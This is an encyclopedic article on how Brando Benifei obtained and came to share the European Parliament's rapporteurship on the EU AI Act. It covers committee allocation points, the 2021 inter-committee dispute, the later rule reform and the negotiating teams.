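# Brando Benifei's appointment as the Socialists and Democrats' co-rapporteur for the EU AI Act

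## How Parliament assigns a proposed law, and how the Socialists and Democrats obtained this one

Brando Benifei is an Italian member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report on a proposed law and leads the negotiations on it. He held that post alone in June 2021, but by December he was one of two co-rapporteurs, who answer jointly for one report. Parliament's group leaders had decided on 1 December that two committees should handle the proposal together, and Parliament afterwards listed Benifei for the internal market committee and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the civil liberties committee. Benifei sits with the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group. The group had obtained the report in May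 2021 through the routine that Parliament's committees use to assign almost every file.

The European Commission presented the proposal on 21 April 2021. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing for Parliament's research service, calls it the first attempt to regulate AI across all sectors. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It allowed "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a machine, if their makers met requirements on data, documentation and human oversight and assessed the systems before selling them. Chatbots and deepfakes faced only transparency duties, and most other software faced no new obligations. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.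 The Commission based the draft on two treaty articles, one on the internal market and one on the protection of personal data. The draft fell under the ordinary legislative procedure, which gives Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, equal power over the text.

### Rapporteurs, shadows and coordinators

Committees do most of Parliament's detailed work on legislation, and the responsible committee usually puts one member, the rapporteur, in charge of each proposal. *The Effect of Inter-institutional Rules on the Division of Power* (Yordanova, 2009) describes the job. The rapporteur organises the committee's discussions and hearings, proposes amendments, builds a majority for the draft report and presents it to the full Parliament. He or she then follows the text through any later readings and represents Parliament in trilogues, the negotiations with the Council and the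 Commission on the final wording. The rapporteur is supposed to speak for the committee and set aside party and national loyalties. But because time is short, whoever writes the first draft largely sets the agenda, and lobbyists direct most of their effort at that person.

Only one group can win a given report, but each of the others may appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates on it for that group. For *Top-down or bottom-up*, Häge and Ringe (2020) interviewed members, assistants and officials about how groups pick their shadows, and checked the answers against data from the 2009–2014 Parliament. They found that shadows are mostly volunteers. Members tell their group which files interest them, and the group's leader in the committee arbitrates when two people want the same one. Groups choose their shadows after the report has gone to another group, usually when the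 rapporteur's name is already known.

That leader is the coordinator. Under Rule 214 of the December 2019 Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2019), each political group may designate one coordinator per committee. The committee's chair convenes the coordinators to prepare decisions, including the appointment of rapporteurs. A committee may also delegate some decisions to them, but never the adoption of a report or an amendment. If the coordinators cannot agree, they may act only by a majority that clearly represents a large majority of the committee. The chair announces the outcome in committee, and it stands unless somebody contests it.

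Formally, the committee appoints the rapporteur. Rule 51(2) requires it to choose one of its members or permanent substitutes. The rule's text appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Damian Boeselager related to 2024/2000(REG)*, alongside a later attempt to amend it. The rule does not cover how the political groups divide reports among themselves.

### The points system

By custom, the political groups divide reports through a kind of auction. Yordanova, who studied reports from 2004 to 2007, found that the Rules of Procedure did not regulate it and that the details differed between committees. Under the common procedure, each group receives points in proportion to its size in the committee. The groups' coordinators meet behind closed doors, and the one whose group has the most points bids first. If two groups bid the same number of points, the report goes to the one with more points left.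 The winning bid is deducted from that group's points, which weakens its position for the next file.

The number of points a group spends on a report need not rise with demand. Coordinators may agree on the number before the bidding starts, or the committee may have a fixed scale. In the period that Yordanova studied, the industry, research and energy committee (ITRE) deducted 1 point for a report on Parliament's own initiative, 2 for a law on which Parliament only gave its opinion, and 3 for a law that Parliament could veto. ITRE also deducted 1 point from a group that passed when its turn came, because small groups might otherwise have saved their points until a report they badly wanted came up. A report that no group wanted could go to the chair for no points.

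Each file is listed at a fixed number of points, and if several groups want it, the one with the most points left gets it. "Auction" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since no group can outbid another. The system works more like a queue in which a group moves back some way each time it takes a file.

The allocation system does not guarantee each group a proportionate share of the important laws. Yordanova found that in 2004–2007 members of the centre-right and liberal groups had an advantage over the Socialists in obtaining reports on laws where Parliament had a veto. An earlier study by Benedetto, which Yordanova discusses, found that the distribution of such reports between 1996 and 2001 was highly proportional to group size. The system also rests on custom, which holds only as long as the larger groups respect it. Science|Business' *Controversy erupts over how rapporteurs for FP10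 and the European Competitiveness Fund* quotes a complaint by Paolo Borchia, of the Patriots for Europe group, that the allocation of the files on the EU's next research programme had bypassed the usual points auction.

The group that wins a report chooses its rapporteur, and the coordinator makes that choice too. Yordanova found no rules for how coordinators should choose. The group may take some time to name someone. Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* reports a later case in which ITRE had assigned a text on data to a group that had not yet picked a rapporteur.

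### The meeting of 27 May 2021

The AI Act went first to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). Its coordinators dealt with the proposal on 27 May 2021, five weeks after the Commission presented it, in a meeting chaired by the Green member Anna Cavazzini. The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2021), the Finnish edition of the committee's minutes, reproduces their decisions in English. The coordinators had two legislative reports to allocate. The European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, took the regulation on machinery products, and the S&D took the AI Act, each for 2 points.

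The coordinators also decided that the committee would not write a separate report on the Commission's policy paper on AI, which had been published with the proposal. Instead, the rapporteur on the AI Act would take the paper into account. The S&D member who became rapporteur would therefore be responsible for all of IMCO's work on the package except the machinery regulation.

Other entries in the same minutes, and in those for 25 January 2022 in the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), help show whether 2 points was a lot. IMCO could lead on a law or advise another committee by writing an opinion. As an associated committee, it had a stronger advisory role, with shared or exclusive competence over parts of the text.

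| Date | File | IMCO's part | Group | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2021 | Machinery products | Lead report | EPP | 2 |
| 27 May 2021 | AI Act | Lead report | S&D | 2 |
| 27 May 2021 | Foreign subsidies | Joint lead or association, still undecided | EPP | 2 or 1 |
| 25 January 2022 | Gas and hydrogen markets (directive) | Opinion, with a request for association | S&D | 1 |
| 25 January 2022 | Products linked to deforestation | Opinion, with a request for association | Greens | 1 |
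| 25 January 2022 | Trans-European transport network | Opinion | EPP | 0.5 |
| 25 January 2022 | Economic coercion by third countries | Opinion | Renew | 0.5 |
| 25 January 2022 | Industrial strategy (not a law) | Opinion | EPP | 0 |

The number of points closely followed the committee's role. Leading on a law took 2 points, an opinion with association 1, and an ordinary opinion on a law half a point. The AI Act, which would govern AI across the whole economy, took the same 2 points as an update of the rules on machines. Neither set of minutes lists fixed values, but the pattern is hard to explain without them, or at least without a settled habit. If so, the 2 points don't indicate how keenly the S&D wanted the AI Act or how many others wanted it.

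On the foreign subsidies file, IMCO was asking for either a joint lead with the trade committee or association, and the coordinators decided that the EPP would use "2 or 1 point depending on the outcome". The natural reading is that a shared lead required the full 2 points. On that scale, the S&D would have used 2 points in May for the AI Act, of which it was left with a half share in December.

The minutes don't give the groups' point balances, so they don't show which group was first in line. A vote IMCO held on 26 May, on an unrelated health file, shows roughly how large each group was. Forty-five members voted: 12 from the EPP, 9 from the S&D, 7 from the liberal group Renew Europe (Renew) and 17 from smaller groups or no group. If points were allotted in proportion to those numbers, the S&D would have started the term with about three quarters as many as the EPP and more than any other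 group except the EPP. The minutes don't show how many points each group had left after nearly two years of using them. At the same meeting, the coordinators agreed to review the points system at midterm, but the minutes don't explain why.

They also contain no rival bids for the AI Act and no reasons for the decision. The EPP may have wanted the file but lacked the points, preferred the machinery file, or agreed with the S&D that each would take one. Such a deal would make some sense, since the two laws were companions. CEIR's *Future EU Regulation on AI* (2021), a notice by the European association of tap and valve makers, reported that the machinery proposal treated any machine whose safety functions relied on AI as high-risk. The even split between the two largest groups is equally consistent with a deal and with ordinary bidding.

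### The choice of Benifei

The decision of 27 May names a group but no member. Six days later Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, presented the proposal to a joint meeting of IMCO and Parliament's special committee on AI. According to the European Parliament's *Πρακτικά* (2021), the Greek edition of the minutes, Christel Schaldemose and Iban García del Blanco spoke for the S&D in the first round of questions. Benifei attended and spoke in the second round. A group would probably have its rapporteur speak early, so it seems the S&D had not yet chosen him or had not yet announced the choice, though the order of speakers is weak evidence.

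CEIR reported in early July that Parliament had designated Benifei on 9 June 2021. The date is plausible, since a formal appointment would naturally follow the proposal's referral to IMCO, and the minutes of January 2022 show that Parliament had announced the referral in plenary on 8 June. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the EU's official record of the law's passage, cannot be used to check the date because it lists rapporteurs for two advisory bodies, the Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions, but none for Parliament.

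Benifei was eligible for the role because he was a member of IMCO. Since 2020 he had also sat on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, a temporary body that Parliament set up to study the subject broadly. *Brando Benifei*, the European Commission's speaker biography for a 2023 forum, lists him as a shadow rapporteur there, so he had been following the committee's report for his group. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, Benifei (2025) describes the special committee as the place where Parliament worked out its approach and built political support for the legislation that followed, but he does not explain how the S&D chose him. The committee did not adopt its final report until 2022, so in June 2021 he could bring experience of its unfinished inquiry to the job but no agreed conclusions.

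Research on other appointments gives reason not to assume that this experience decided the matter. Yordanova found that members with relevant education or professional expertise received more reports on laws where Parliament only gave an opinion. Expertise made no detectable difference for laws where Parliament had a veto, which include the AI Act. Disloyalty to the group reduced a member's chances of receiving either kind of report. Table.Media's *Apéro* (2021), a column from the week before the December decision, complained that groups often do not put people with the necessary expertise first when assigning reports, because a report brings profile and power whether or not its holder is competent.

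*Discretion and agency loss* (Obholzer, Hurka and Kaeding, 2019) used data from 2009–2014 to test whether coordinators favour members whose views are close to those of the coordinator's own national party, the group, the committee or Parliament as a whole. It measured members' views by experts' ratings of their national parties. Only closeness to the coordinator's national party mattered, and only on European integration, not on the left–right scale. For ordinary legislation, a member from the coordinator's own party could expect about 0.1 reports per half-term, compared with 0.02 for a member from the most distant party. Few members are that distant, so the typical gap is smaller. These averages over a whole Parliament cannot establish why one coordinator chose one member in June 2021, but they make it likely that Benifei's standing with the S&D's coordinator in IMCO played some part alongside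 his work on AI.

Benifei remained the sole rapporteur through the autumn. Madiega's briefing, dated November 2021, lists him in that role, with shadow rapporteurs from five other groups. It labels IMCO's role as the responsible committee "provisional" because other committees had challenged IMCO's claim to the file.

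## The dispute between committees and the joint procedure that settled it

Four committees objected to IMCO's control of the AI Act in the summer of 2021: the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), the legal affairs committee (JURI), ITRE, and the culture and education committee (CULT). They asked for different levels of influence over the law, because Parliament's rules at the time offered a second committee three. The May 2023 edition of the Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2023) still had all three levels, in Rules 56, 57 and 58.

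### Opinion, association and joint lead

An opinion under Rule 56 gave the advising committee the least influence. The committee appointed its own rapporteur or had its chair send a letter. On a proposed law, its opinion consisted of amendments limited to its own field. The lead committee had to vote on these amendments but could reject all of them, and the advising committee could not then put them to the full Parliament. The advising committee's chair and rapporteur could attend the lead committee's meetings on the file, but only as advisers.

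Under Rule 57, a committee could be associated with another committee's report when a matter fell almost equally to several committees or had parts that belonged to different ones. The lead committee drafted the report and voted on it, but had to agree the timetable with the associated committee. The chairs and rapporteurs also had to agree which parts of the text fell under exclusive competence and which under shared competence. Where the associated committee had exclusive competence, the lead committee had to accept its amendments without a vote. If the lead committee refused, the associated committee could table them in plenary. On matters of shared competence, the lead committee could vote the amendments down, and the associated committee could then table them again in plenary.

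Rule 58, the joint committee procedure, was available only if a matter was of major importance and fell "indissociably" within the competences of several committees. The committees' rapporteurs wrote one draft report, and their members examined it and voted on it together, with the chairs presiding jointly. Neither committee therefore had to accept the other's amendments without a vote. The committees could use the powers of a lead committee only when they acted together, so a rapporteur who had been working alone now needed the agreement of a second one. Parliament could combine the procedure with association, and then two lead committees might still have to accept a third committee's amendments on some articles.

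Committees that could not agree on their level of involvement took the question to the Conference of Committee Chairs, which brings together the chairs of all committees. Antonio Tajani, an Italian member of the EPP, chaired it in 2021. It tried to broker an agreement and, if that failed, recommended a solution. The Conference of Presidents, which consists of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, then made the decision.

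### From the referral to the recommendation

When IMCO's coordinators gave the AI Act to the S&D in May, the European Parliament's minutes listed ITRE, LIBE, JURI and the environment committee, but not CULT, to give opinions. Parliament announced the referral to IMCO in plenary on 8 June. LIBE then requested the joint procedure under Rule 58, while JURI and ITRE challenged IMCO's lead outright. CULT asked for association under Rule 57.

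IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini, wrote to the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs to answer all four claims. According to the European Parliament's *Protokols* (2021), the Latvian edition of IMCO's minutes for 11 October, she asked to keep the lead and offered cooperation under Rules 56 and 57. Under her offer, the other committees could advise or become associated, but could not share the lead. IMCO was itself demanding a joint lead on the foreign subsidies file, so it did not object to joint leads in principle.

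The minutes record what each committee wanted from the AI Act but not why. LIBE's case is the easiest to reconstruct. The proposal rested partly on the treaty article on personal data and covered facial recognition by the police. The European Parliament's minutes for January 2022 show LIBE using the data argument in another dispute, over a proposal on political advertising, where it claimed exclusive competence over two articles because they involved the processing of personal data. It probably argued along similar lines in 2021. There is less evidence of the reasons of JURI, ITRE and CULT.

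A committee's request does not show what it expected to get. On political advertising, CULT first asked for "at least" Rule 57, then three days later asked for Rule 58, arguing that some political advertisements run on television or in the press. IMCO's minutes call the second request disproportionate. Committees had good reason to ask for more than they expected, so ITRE may have sought the lead on the AI Act as a way to become an associated committee.

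The chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs held a virtual meeting with the chairs of the committees concerned on 29 September, without result. The recommendation of 8 October proposed that JURI share the lead with IMCO and that the other three become associated committees. LIBE, which had asked for the joint lead, would have had only shared competence, the same status as CULT. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported six days later that the proposal seemed to be reviving the conflict.

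### The decision of 1 December

The group leaders took almost eight weeks to respond. On 25 November they settled two other disputes involving IMCO but left this one open. IMCO's coordinators were still waiting when they met late on the morning of 1 December. The decision came that evening, according to a second article in the same series, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), published the next day.

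| Committee | What it asked for | Recommendation, 8 October | Decision, 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | To keep the sole lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
| JURI | The lead | Joint lead with IMCO | "Rule 57+", exclusive and shared competence |
| LIBE | A joint lead | Association, shared competence | Joint lead with IMCO |
| ITRE | The lead | Association, exclusive and shared competence | As recommended |
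| CULT | Association | Association, shared competence | As recommended |

The decision largely swapped the positions of JURI and LIBE, but JURI received more than the recommendation had offered LIBE. It gained exclusive competence over some provisions, as well as whatever the plus sign in "Rule 57+" meant. The Rules of Procedure contain no Rule 57+, but IMCO's minutes use "Rule 56+" for an opinion with extra rights, which in one case included invitations to the lead committee's hearings and its meetings of shadow rapporteurs. Rule 57+ was presumably association with similar extra rights.

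Once the committee chairs recommended a joint procedure on 8 October, Benifei was likely to lose his position as sole rapporteur, because IMCO would have shared the lead under either the chairs' version or the group leaders'. The group leaders' change affected whom he would share the position with. That change is hard to explain by the rules alone, since both bodies had to decide which committees' competences the AI Act fell inseparably within, and they reached different answers about the same text.

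The minutes do not record which groups pressed for LIBE. In early December, *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco, reported that Axel Voss, an EPP member of JURI, was somewhat unhappy because he would have preferred his own committee to lead. Voss later wrote JURI's opinion, so he would probably have become Benifei's co-rapporteur if the recommendation had stood. The post went instead to Tudorache, of Renew.

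Voss's complaint does not establish that Renew and the S&D outvoted the EPP, because he spoke for himself and his complaint does not show what the EPP's leader did in the Conference of Presidents. Renew clearly gained from the result, but that motive is weak evidence of what its leader argued for. The S&D's interest is even harder to determine, since it kept half of the lead in both versions.

### How unusual the change was

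The group leaders usually followed the committee chairs' recommendations. IMCO's minutes from May 2021, December 2021 and January 2022 record the outcomes of eight of them. The European Parliament's minutes of 27 May cover five that the leaders decided on 29 April. The European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), the Danish edition of the minutes for 1 December, adds the two from 25 November. The January minutes cover the AI Act. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in the list are the EU's laws on online platforms' responsibilities and on the market power of the largest platforms.

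| File | Recommendation | Group leaders' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | IMCO leads; LIBE, JURI and ITRE associated | Endorsed |
| Digital Markets Act | IMCO leads; economic affairs committee and ITRE associated | Endorsed |
| Cybersecurity | IMCO gives only an opinion | Endorsed |
| Digital public sphere (not a law) | CULT leads; JURI associated; IMCO gives an opinion | Endorsed |
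| Batteries | IMCO and environment committee lead jointly; ITRE associated | Changed: environment committee leads; IMCO and ITRE associated |
| Machinery products | IMCO leads; employment committee gives an opinion | Endorsed |
| Consumer credit | IMCO leads; economic affairs committee gives an opinion | Endorsed |
| AI Act | IMCO and JURI lead jointly; LIBE, ITRE and CULT associated | Changed: IMCO and LIBE lead jointly; JURI, ITRE and CULT associated |

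The leaders changed two of the eight recommendations, the only two that proposed a joint lead. This could be chance, since eight cases are few and all of them involved IMCO. A plausible explanation is that a joint lead creates a second rapporteur, a valuable post for another group, so group leaders had more at stake than when they were deciding whether a committee should be associated. On batteries, they removed the joint lead. The AI Act is the only one of the eight cases in which they kept a joint lead but replaced one of the committees.

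The AI Act also stands out because IMCO had to share the lead. On the two platform laws, machinery and consumer credit, IMCO began as the lead committee and remained the only one. The economic affairs committee tried to take over consumer credit entirely, much as JURI and ITRE tried with the AI Act, but got only an ordinary opinion. The employment committee wanted association on machinery, but IMCO replied that the proposal contained no provisions on health and safety at work, and the employment committee also got only an opinion. By recommending a joint lead on the AI Act, the committee chairs had already treated the rival claims as much stronger than those. The leaders were similarly reluctant to replace a lead committee the following year. Agence Europe's *‘Chips Act’, European Parliament Conference of Presidents confirms Industry and Research Committee* reports that they kept ITRE in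 charge of the Chips Act after a disagreement with JURI and IMCO.

The AI Act decision may have come about in the same way as the change in the battery case, which the minutes attribute to "a Political Groups' proposal". In the same autumn as the AI Act dispute, the leaders also departed from a first plan on "Fit for 55", a package of climate laws. Agence Europe's *‘Fit for 55’, European Parliament Conference of Presidents postpones decision* (2021) reports that on 14 October they put off dividing the package between committees. One source blamed a lack of time, and another said that the EPP and Renew opposed an alternative proposal by the S&D. Agence Europe reported that six days later the leaders approved an alternative that the three groups had submitted together.

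A deal of this kind is also the most likely explanation for the AI Act decision. The timing fits, since 54 days passed between the recommendation and the decision, compared with 14 for machinery and 27 for consumer credit. If there was one, the EPP may have accepted LIBE's joint lead in return for JURI's exclusive competences or for something on another file, but this is a guess.

### The cost in time and the later change to the rules

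Parliament took 176 days from the referral to decide which committees would lead. Joint work began almost eight weeks later, with the Christmas break in between. IMCO and LIBE first met together on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission had presented the proposal. The European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022), the minutes of that meeting, lists Benifei and Tudorache as rapporteurs, with Cavazzini and LIBE's chair, Juan Fernando López Aguilar, presiding. Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022) describes two and a half hours of questions to Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department in charge of the proposal. In March, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that substantive work had taken almost a year to get under way.

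The dispute did not cause all of that delay, since even an undisputed report takes months to draft. The machinery regulation, which IMCO's coordinators allocated on the same day, offers a rough comparison. Its rapporteur, Ivan Štefanec of the EPP, faced a dispute with the employment committee until 25 November, yet by 1 December he had produced a draft report and IMCO was already discussing amendments to it. Štefanec could probably work during the dispute because the committees were arguing only about an associated role and nobody had challenged IMCO's lead. On the AI Act, the lead itself was in doubt. Meanwhile, according to eco, the Slovenian presidency of the Council had a compromise text on the AI Act's first seven articles and annexes by 29 November.

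The delay to the AI Act soon became an argument for reform. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022), published that October, opened with the months lost between April and December 2021 as just one example. *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024) reports that the group leaders set up a working group in January 2023 and endorsed its recommendations that December, and that Parliament adopted the changes on 10 April 2024. Parliament's decision (European Parliament, 2024) brought them into force on 16 July 2024, with transitional arrangements for unfinished laws under the old Rules 56, 57 and 58.

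Parliament's President now refers a proposal to one committee, or to as many as three acting jointly. A committee or political group that objects has two weeks to challenge the referral, and must justify the challenge in writing and propose a worked-out alternative. If no one challenges the referral, it becomes final. If someone does, the group leaders may ask the committee chairs for a recommendation, which is due at the chairs' next meeting. The leaders decide at their own next meeting if they receive the recommendation at least a week before it. For the AI Act, the last day for a challenge would have been 22 June 2021.

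The reform also abolished associated committee status, which JURI, ITRE and CULT had received in December 2021. Under the European Parliament's current Rule 57, a committee may give an ordinary opinion only if a matter falls to a substantial extent within its competence. As Mańko explains, committees that give opinions may now table their rejected amendments directly in plenary, as associated committees could before. But the lead committee no longer has to accept any amendments from their opinions without a vote. A joint procedure can involve at most three committees, and the rules now state that their members count as a single committee for quorums and majorities. When more than three committees have an equal claim, the group leaders may, as a last resort, propose a temporary committee for that one law.

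These changes mainly shorten disputes between committees. The group leaders still make the final decision and may choose a different committee from the one the chairs recommend. Disputes also still occur. In December 2025, Parliament settled one over amendments to the AI Act itself by confirming IMCO and LIBE as joint leads (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*).

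## Who negotiated for Parliament

The decision of 1 December 2021 paired Benifei with Tudorache. It also enlarged the team around them, because every political group now needed a negotiator in both IMCO and LIBE. Five more committees wrote opinions, each with its own rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs. Two of them, JURI and ITRE, had the final say in committee over some articles.

### Tudorache and the special committee on AI

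Tudorache chaired the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, where Benifei was a shadow rapporteur, so the two already knew each other's views on AI. Renew had secured the chair in early 2020, when it, the EPP and the S&D divided up the leadership of several new bodies. The S&D got a committee on disinformation and a subcommittee on tax.

The groups agreed on who would chair the AI committee before they agreed on what it would do. Petitjean and Fontana reported in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees* that the S&D wanted it to deal only with AI, while Renew wanted a broader mandate for digital affairs. The article linked the disagreement to the many reports on digital policy that the groups had already divided among themselves, which a committee with a broad mandate could have overlapped with. Its eventual name, with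 AI first and the "digital age" second, looks like a compromise. The dispute was over who would handle digital policy, not how strictly the EU should regulate AI, so it is a poor guide to how well the two groups would work together on the AI Act.

Tudorache came to the AI Act with an overview of the subject and experience chairing discussions of it, which probably made him Renew's natural candidate. He had no draft articles that the groups had already agreed, because the special committee could write only non-legislative reports. The committee's work also ended at a convenient time. Table.Media reported on 23 March 2022 that it was finishing that week and that its findings would feed into the AI Act. The amendments by JURI's members date from the following day, and those by ITRE's members from a week later.

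In January 2022, the co-rapporteurs set out their aims in a European Parliament press release. Benifei, the Socialist, wanted to protect citizens and consumers while encouraging innovation, especially by small firms and start-ups. Tudorache, the liberal, wanted to balance fundamental rights with Europe's competitiveness. These aims don't clearly reflect their political differences, but politicians rarely emphasize such differences at the start of a negotiation.

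### The S&D's negotiators

Because Renew held the LIBE post, the S&D had a shadow rapporteur there, Petar Vitanov. The European Parliament's *Minuti Laqgħa tal-21 ta' Marzu 2022* (2022), the Maltese edition of the minutes of a joint hearing, lists him and Tudorache as substitute members of LIBE.

Vitanov had written Parliament's report on AI in criminal law and its use by the police and courts, which Parliament adopted as a resolution on 6 October 2021. It called for a ban on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public spaces. Moje Państwo's *EU AI Act*, a Polish website's summary of CULT's opinion, links the same demand in that opinion to the resolution. The resolution was not binding in the AI Act negotiations, but it let Vitanov defend a stricter rule than the Commission's partial ban as Parliament's existing view and not just his group's.

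The S&D also had a member working on each of the five committee opinions. Iban García del Blanco, who had questioned Vestager for the group in June 2021, was shadow rapporteur in the legal affairs and culture committees, according to Parltrack's *14 Shadow opinions of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO*. Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists her as shadow rapporteur in the industry committee, along with her 113 amendments, and its *2 Shadow opinions of César LUENA* lists Luena in the same role in the environment committee. The S&D's Josianne Cutajar was rapporteur for the transport committee's opinion, published as the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022) and dated 12 July.

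| Committee | Part in the AI Act | Rapporteur | S&D member on the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | Joint lead | Brando Benifei (S&D) | Benifei |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Dragoș Tudorache (Renew) | Petar Vitanov |
| JURI | Associated | Axel Voss (EPP) | Iban García del Blanco |
| ITRE | Associated | Eva Maydell (EPP) | Miapetra Kumpula-Natri |
| CULT | Associated | Marcel Kolaja (Greens) | Iban García del Blanco |
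| Environment | Ordinary opinion | Susana Solís Pérez (Renew) | César Luena |
| Transport | Ordinary opinion | Josianne Cutajar (S&D) | Cutajar |

These members coordinated their work to some extent. Eight S&D members, including Kumpula-Natri, García del Blanco and Cutajar, put their names to the first amendment in the European Parliament's *Amendments 127* (2022), which lists the changes members proposed to ITRE's draft opinion. Tiemo Wölken, another S&D member, tabled amendments in JURI. Parltrack's *165 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes two new recitals (explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles) that match Kumpula-Natri's in ITRE word for word. One would have extended a set of ethical principles to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The other explained what "AI literacy" meant and why citizens as well as companies needed it.

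There is little evidence of disagreement within the group. Kumpula-Natri's list contains two amendments to the recital on systems that manipulate people. One kept the Commission's description of systems "intended" to distort behaviour, while the other, like Wölken's in JURI, covered any system "used" to do so. The difference matters because intention is hard to prove. But members sometimes table a fallback version of their own amendment, so the two versions don't necessarily reflect disagreement.

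The S&D group was united in the committee votes on two of the opinions. All 13 S&D members who took part voted for ITRE's opinion, which passed by 61 votes to 2. Both votes against came from The Left. CULT adopted its opinion by 24 votes to none, without abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence adopted* (2022). However, votes like these come after the bargaining, so they would not show disagreements that members had already settled.

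### The other groups' negotiators

The March 2024 edition of Madiega's briefing lists 12 shadow rapporteurs. Renew was in the opposite position to the S&D: it had a rapporteur in LIBE and needed a shadow in IMCO, Svenja Hahn. The groups without a rapporteur had two shadows each:

- EPP: Deirdre Clune and Axel Voss
- Greens: Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim Van Sparrentak
- European Conservatives and Reformists: Rob Rooken and Kosma Złotowski
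- Identity and Democracy, a group further to the right: Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison
- The Left: Cornelia Ernst and Kateřina Konečná

Most of this team was probably in place from the start. The European Parliament's *Minuti Laqgħa tal-25 ta' Jannar 2022* (2022), the Maltese minutes of the first joint meeting, lists the speakers in order. The first 12 were the two co-rapporteurs and all the shadows on Madiega's later list except Madison and Ernst.

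Voss wrote JURI's opinion and also negotiated on the joint report as a shadow rapporteur. He could therefore help write JURI's amendments and then take part in the talks on the rest of the law.

### The articles that JURI and ITRE controlled

Benifei and Tudorache were responsible for the whole report, but the JURI and ITRE committees had exclusive competence over some articles. *KI-VO*, a German overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), shows how Parliament divided the articles.

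| Committee | Exclusive competence |
|---|---|
| JURI | Information for users (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), transparency duties for certain systems (Article 52), codes of conduct (Article 69) |
| ITRE | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), measures for small firms and start-ups (Article 55) |

CULT had a say in Article 6, on which systems counted as high-risk, but no exclusive competence.

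Some of the six articles that JURI and ITRE controlled were central to the law. Three were among Articles 8 to 15, which set the draft's requirements for high-risk systems, and another, Article 52, contained the duties on chatbots and deepfakes. Benifei and Tudorache kept control of the bans, the list of high-risk uses, and the rules on risk management and data.

The EPP had no co-rapporteur, but it was compensated a good deal by having the rapporteur in both committees with exclusive competence. Table.Media reported in December 2021 that the ITRE opinion had gone to the EPP "as expected" and that Maydell would write it.

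Exclusive competence belonged to the committee, though, not its rapporteur, so other groups could still amend the text there, and Maydell and Voss needed a majority. Voss's opinion, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), followed on 12 September, after JURI's members had tabled their own proposals. Wölken had wanted a recital on human oversight to single out decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or otherwise significant effects. Parliament's final version of Article 14 contains almost the same phrase. The wording resembles EU data protection law, so someone else may also have suggested it, but it shows that an S&D idea could end up in an article for which an EPP member was responsible.

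### What happened to Article 15

Article 15 shows the effect of exclusive competence. The Commission wanted high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), adopted on 14 June, Maydell said she wanted "high but realistic standards". The committee made nine amendments to the article. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023, as published on EUR-Lex, also has nine, on the same paragraphs.

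| Subject | Commission, 2021 | ITRE, June 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Adds safety, security by design and state-of-the-art measures | Same as ITRE |
| How to measure accuracy and robustness | No provision | The European Artificial Intelligence Board brings together national measurement authorities and gives non-binding guidance | The AI Office does this, with national and international authorities |
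| New cybersecurity problems | No provision | The EU's cybersecurity agency works alongside the Board | Same as ITRE |
| Accuracy figures | Instructions must state them | Adds that the language must be clear and not misleading | Same as ITRE |
| Errors and faults | Systems must be resilient | Measures must make systems "as resilient as possible" | Same as ITRE |
| Backup systems | One way to achieve robustness | Adds a role for the provider, with users' input where necessary | Same as ITRE |
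| Systems that keep learning | Developers must deal with biased feedback loops | Adds malicious manipulation of inputs | Same as ITRE |
| Attacks by outsiders | Systems must resist attempts to alter their use or performance | Adds their behaviour and outputs | Same as ITRE |
| Defences against attacks on AI | Cover poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and model flaws | Add poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality | Same as ITRE |

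Eight of ITRE's nine amendments survived word for word, and not all of them made the law stricter. ITRE listed more kinds of attack, but it also softened the Commission's requirement that systems be resilient to errors, and high-risk systems now "should" achieve the appropriate level of accuracy.

The ninth amendment changed very little. The Commission had proposed a board of national authorities to help apply the law, but Parliament replaced it with an AI Office, so the paragraph on measurement had to name the new body. The amendment also added the words "and international" and corrected a grammatical error in ITRE's text. ITRE presumably had no objection, since it could have tabled its original wording again in plenary.

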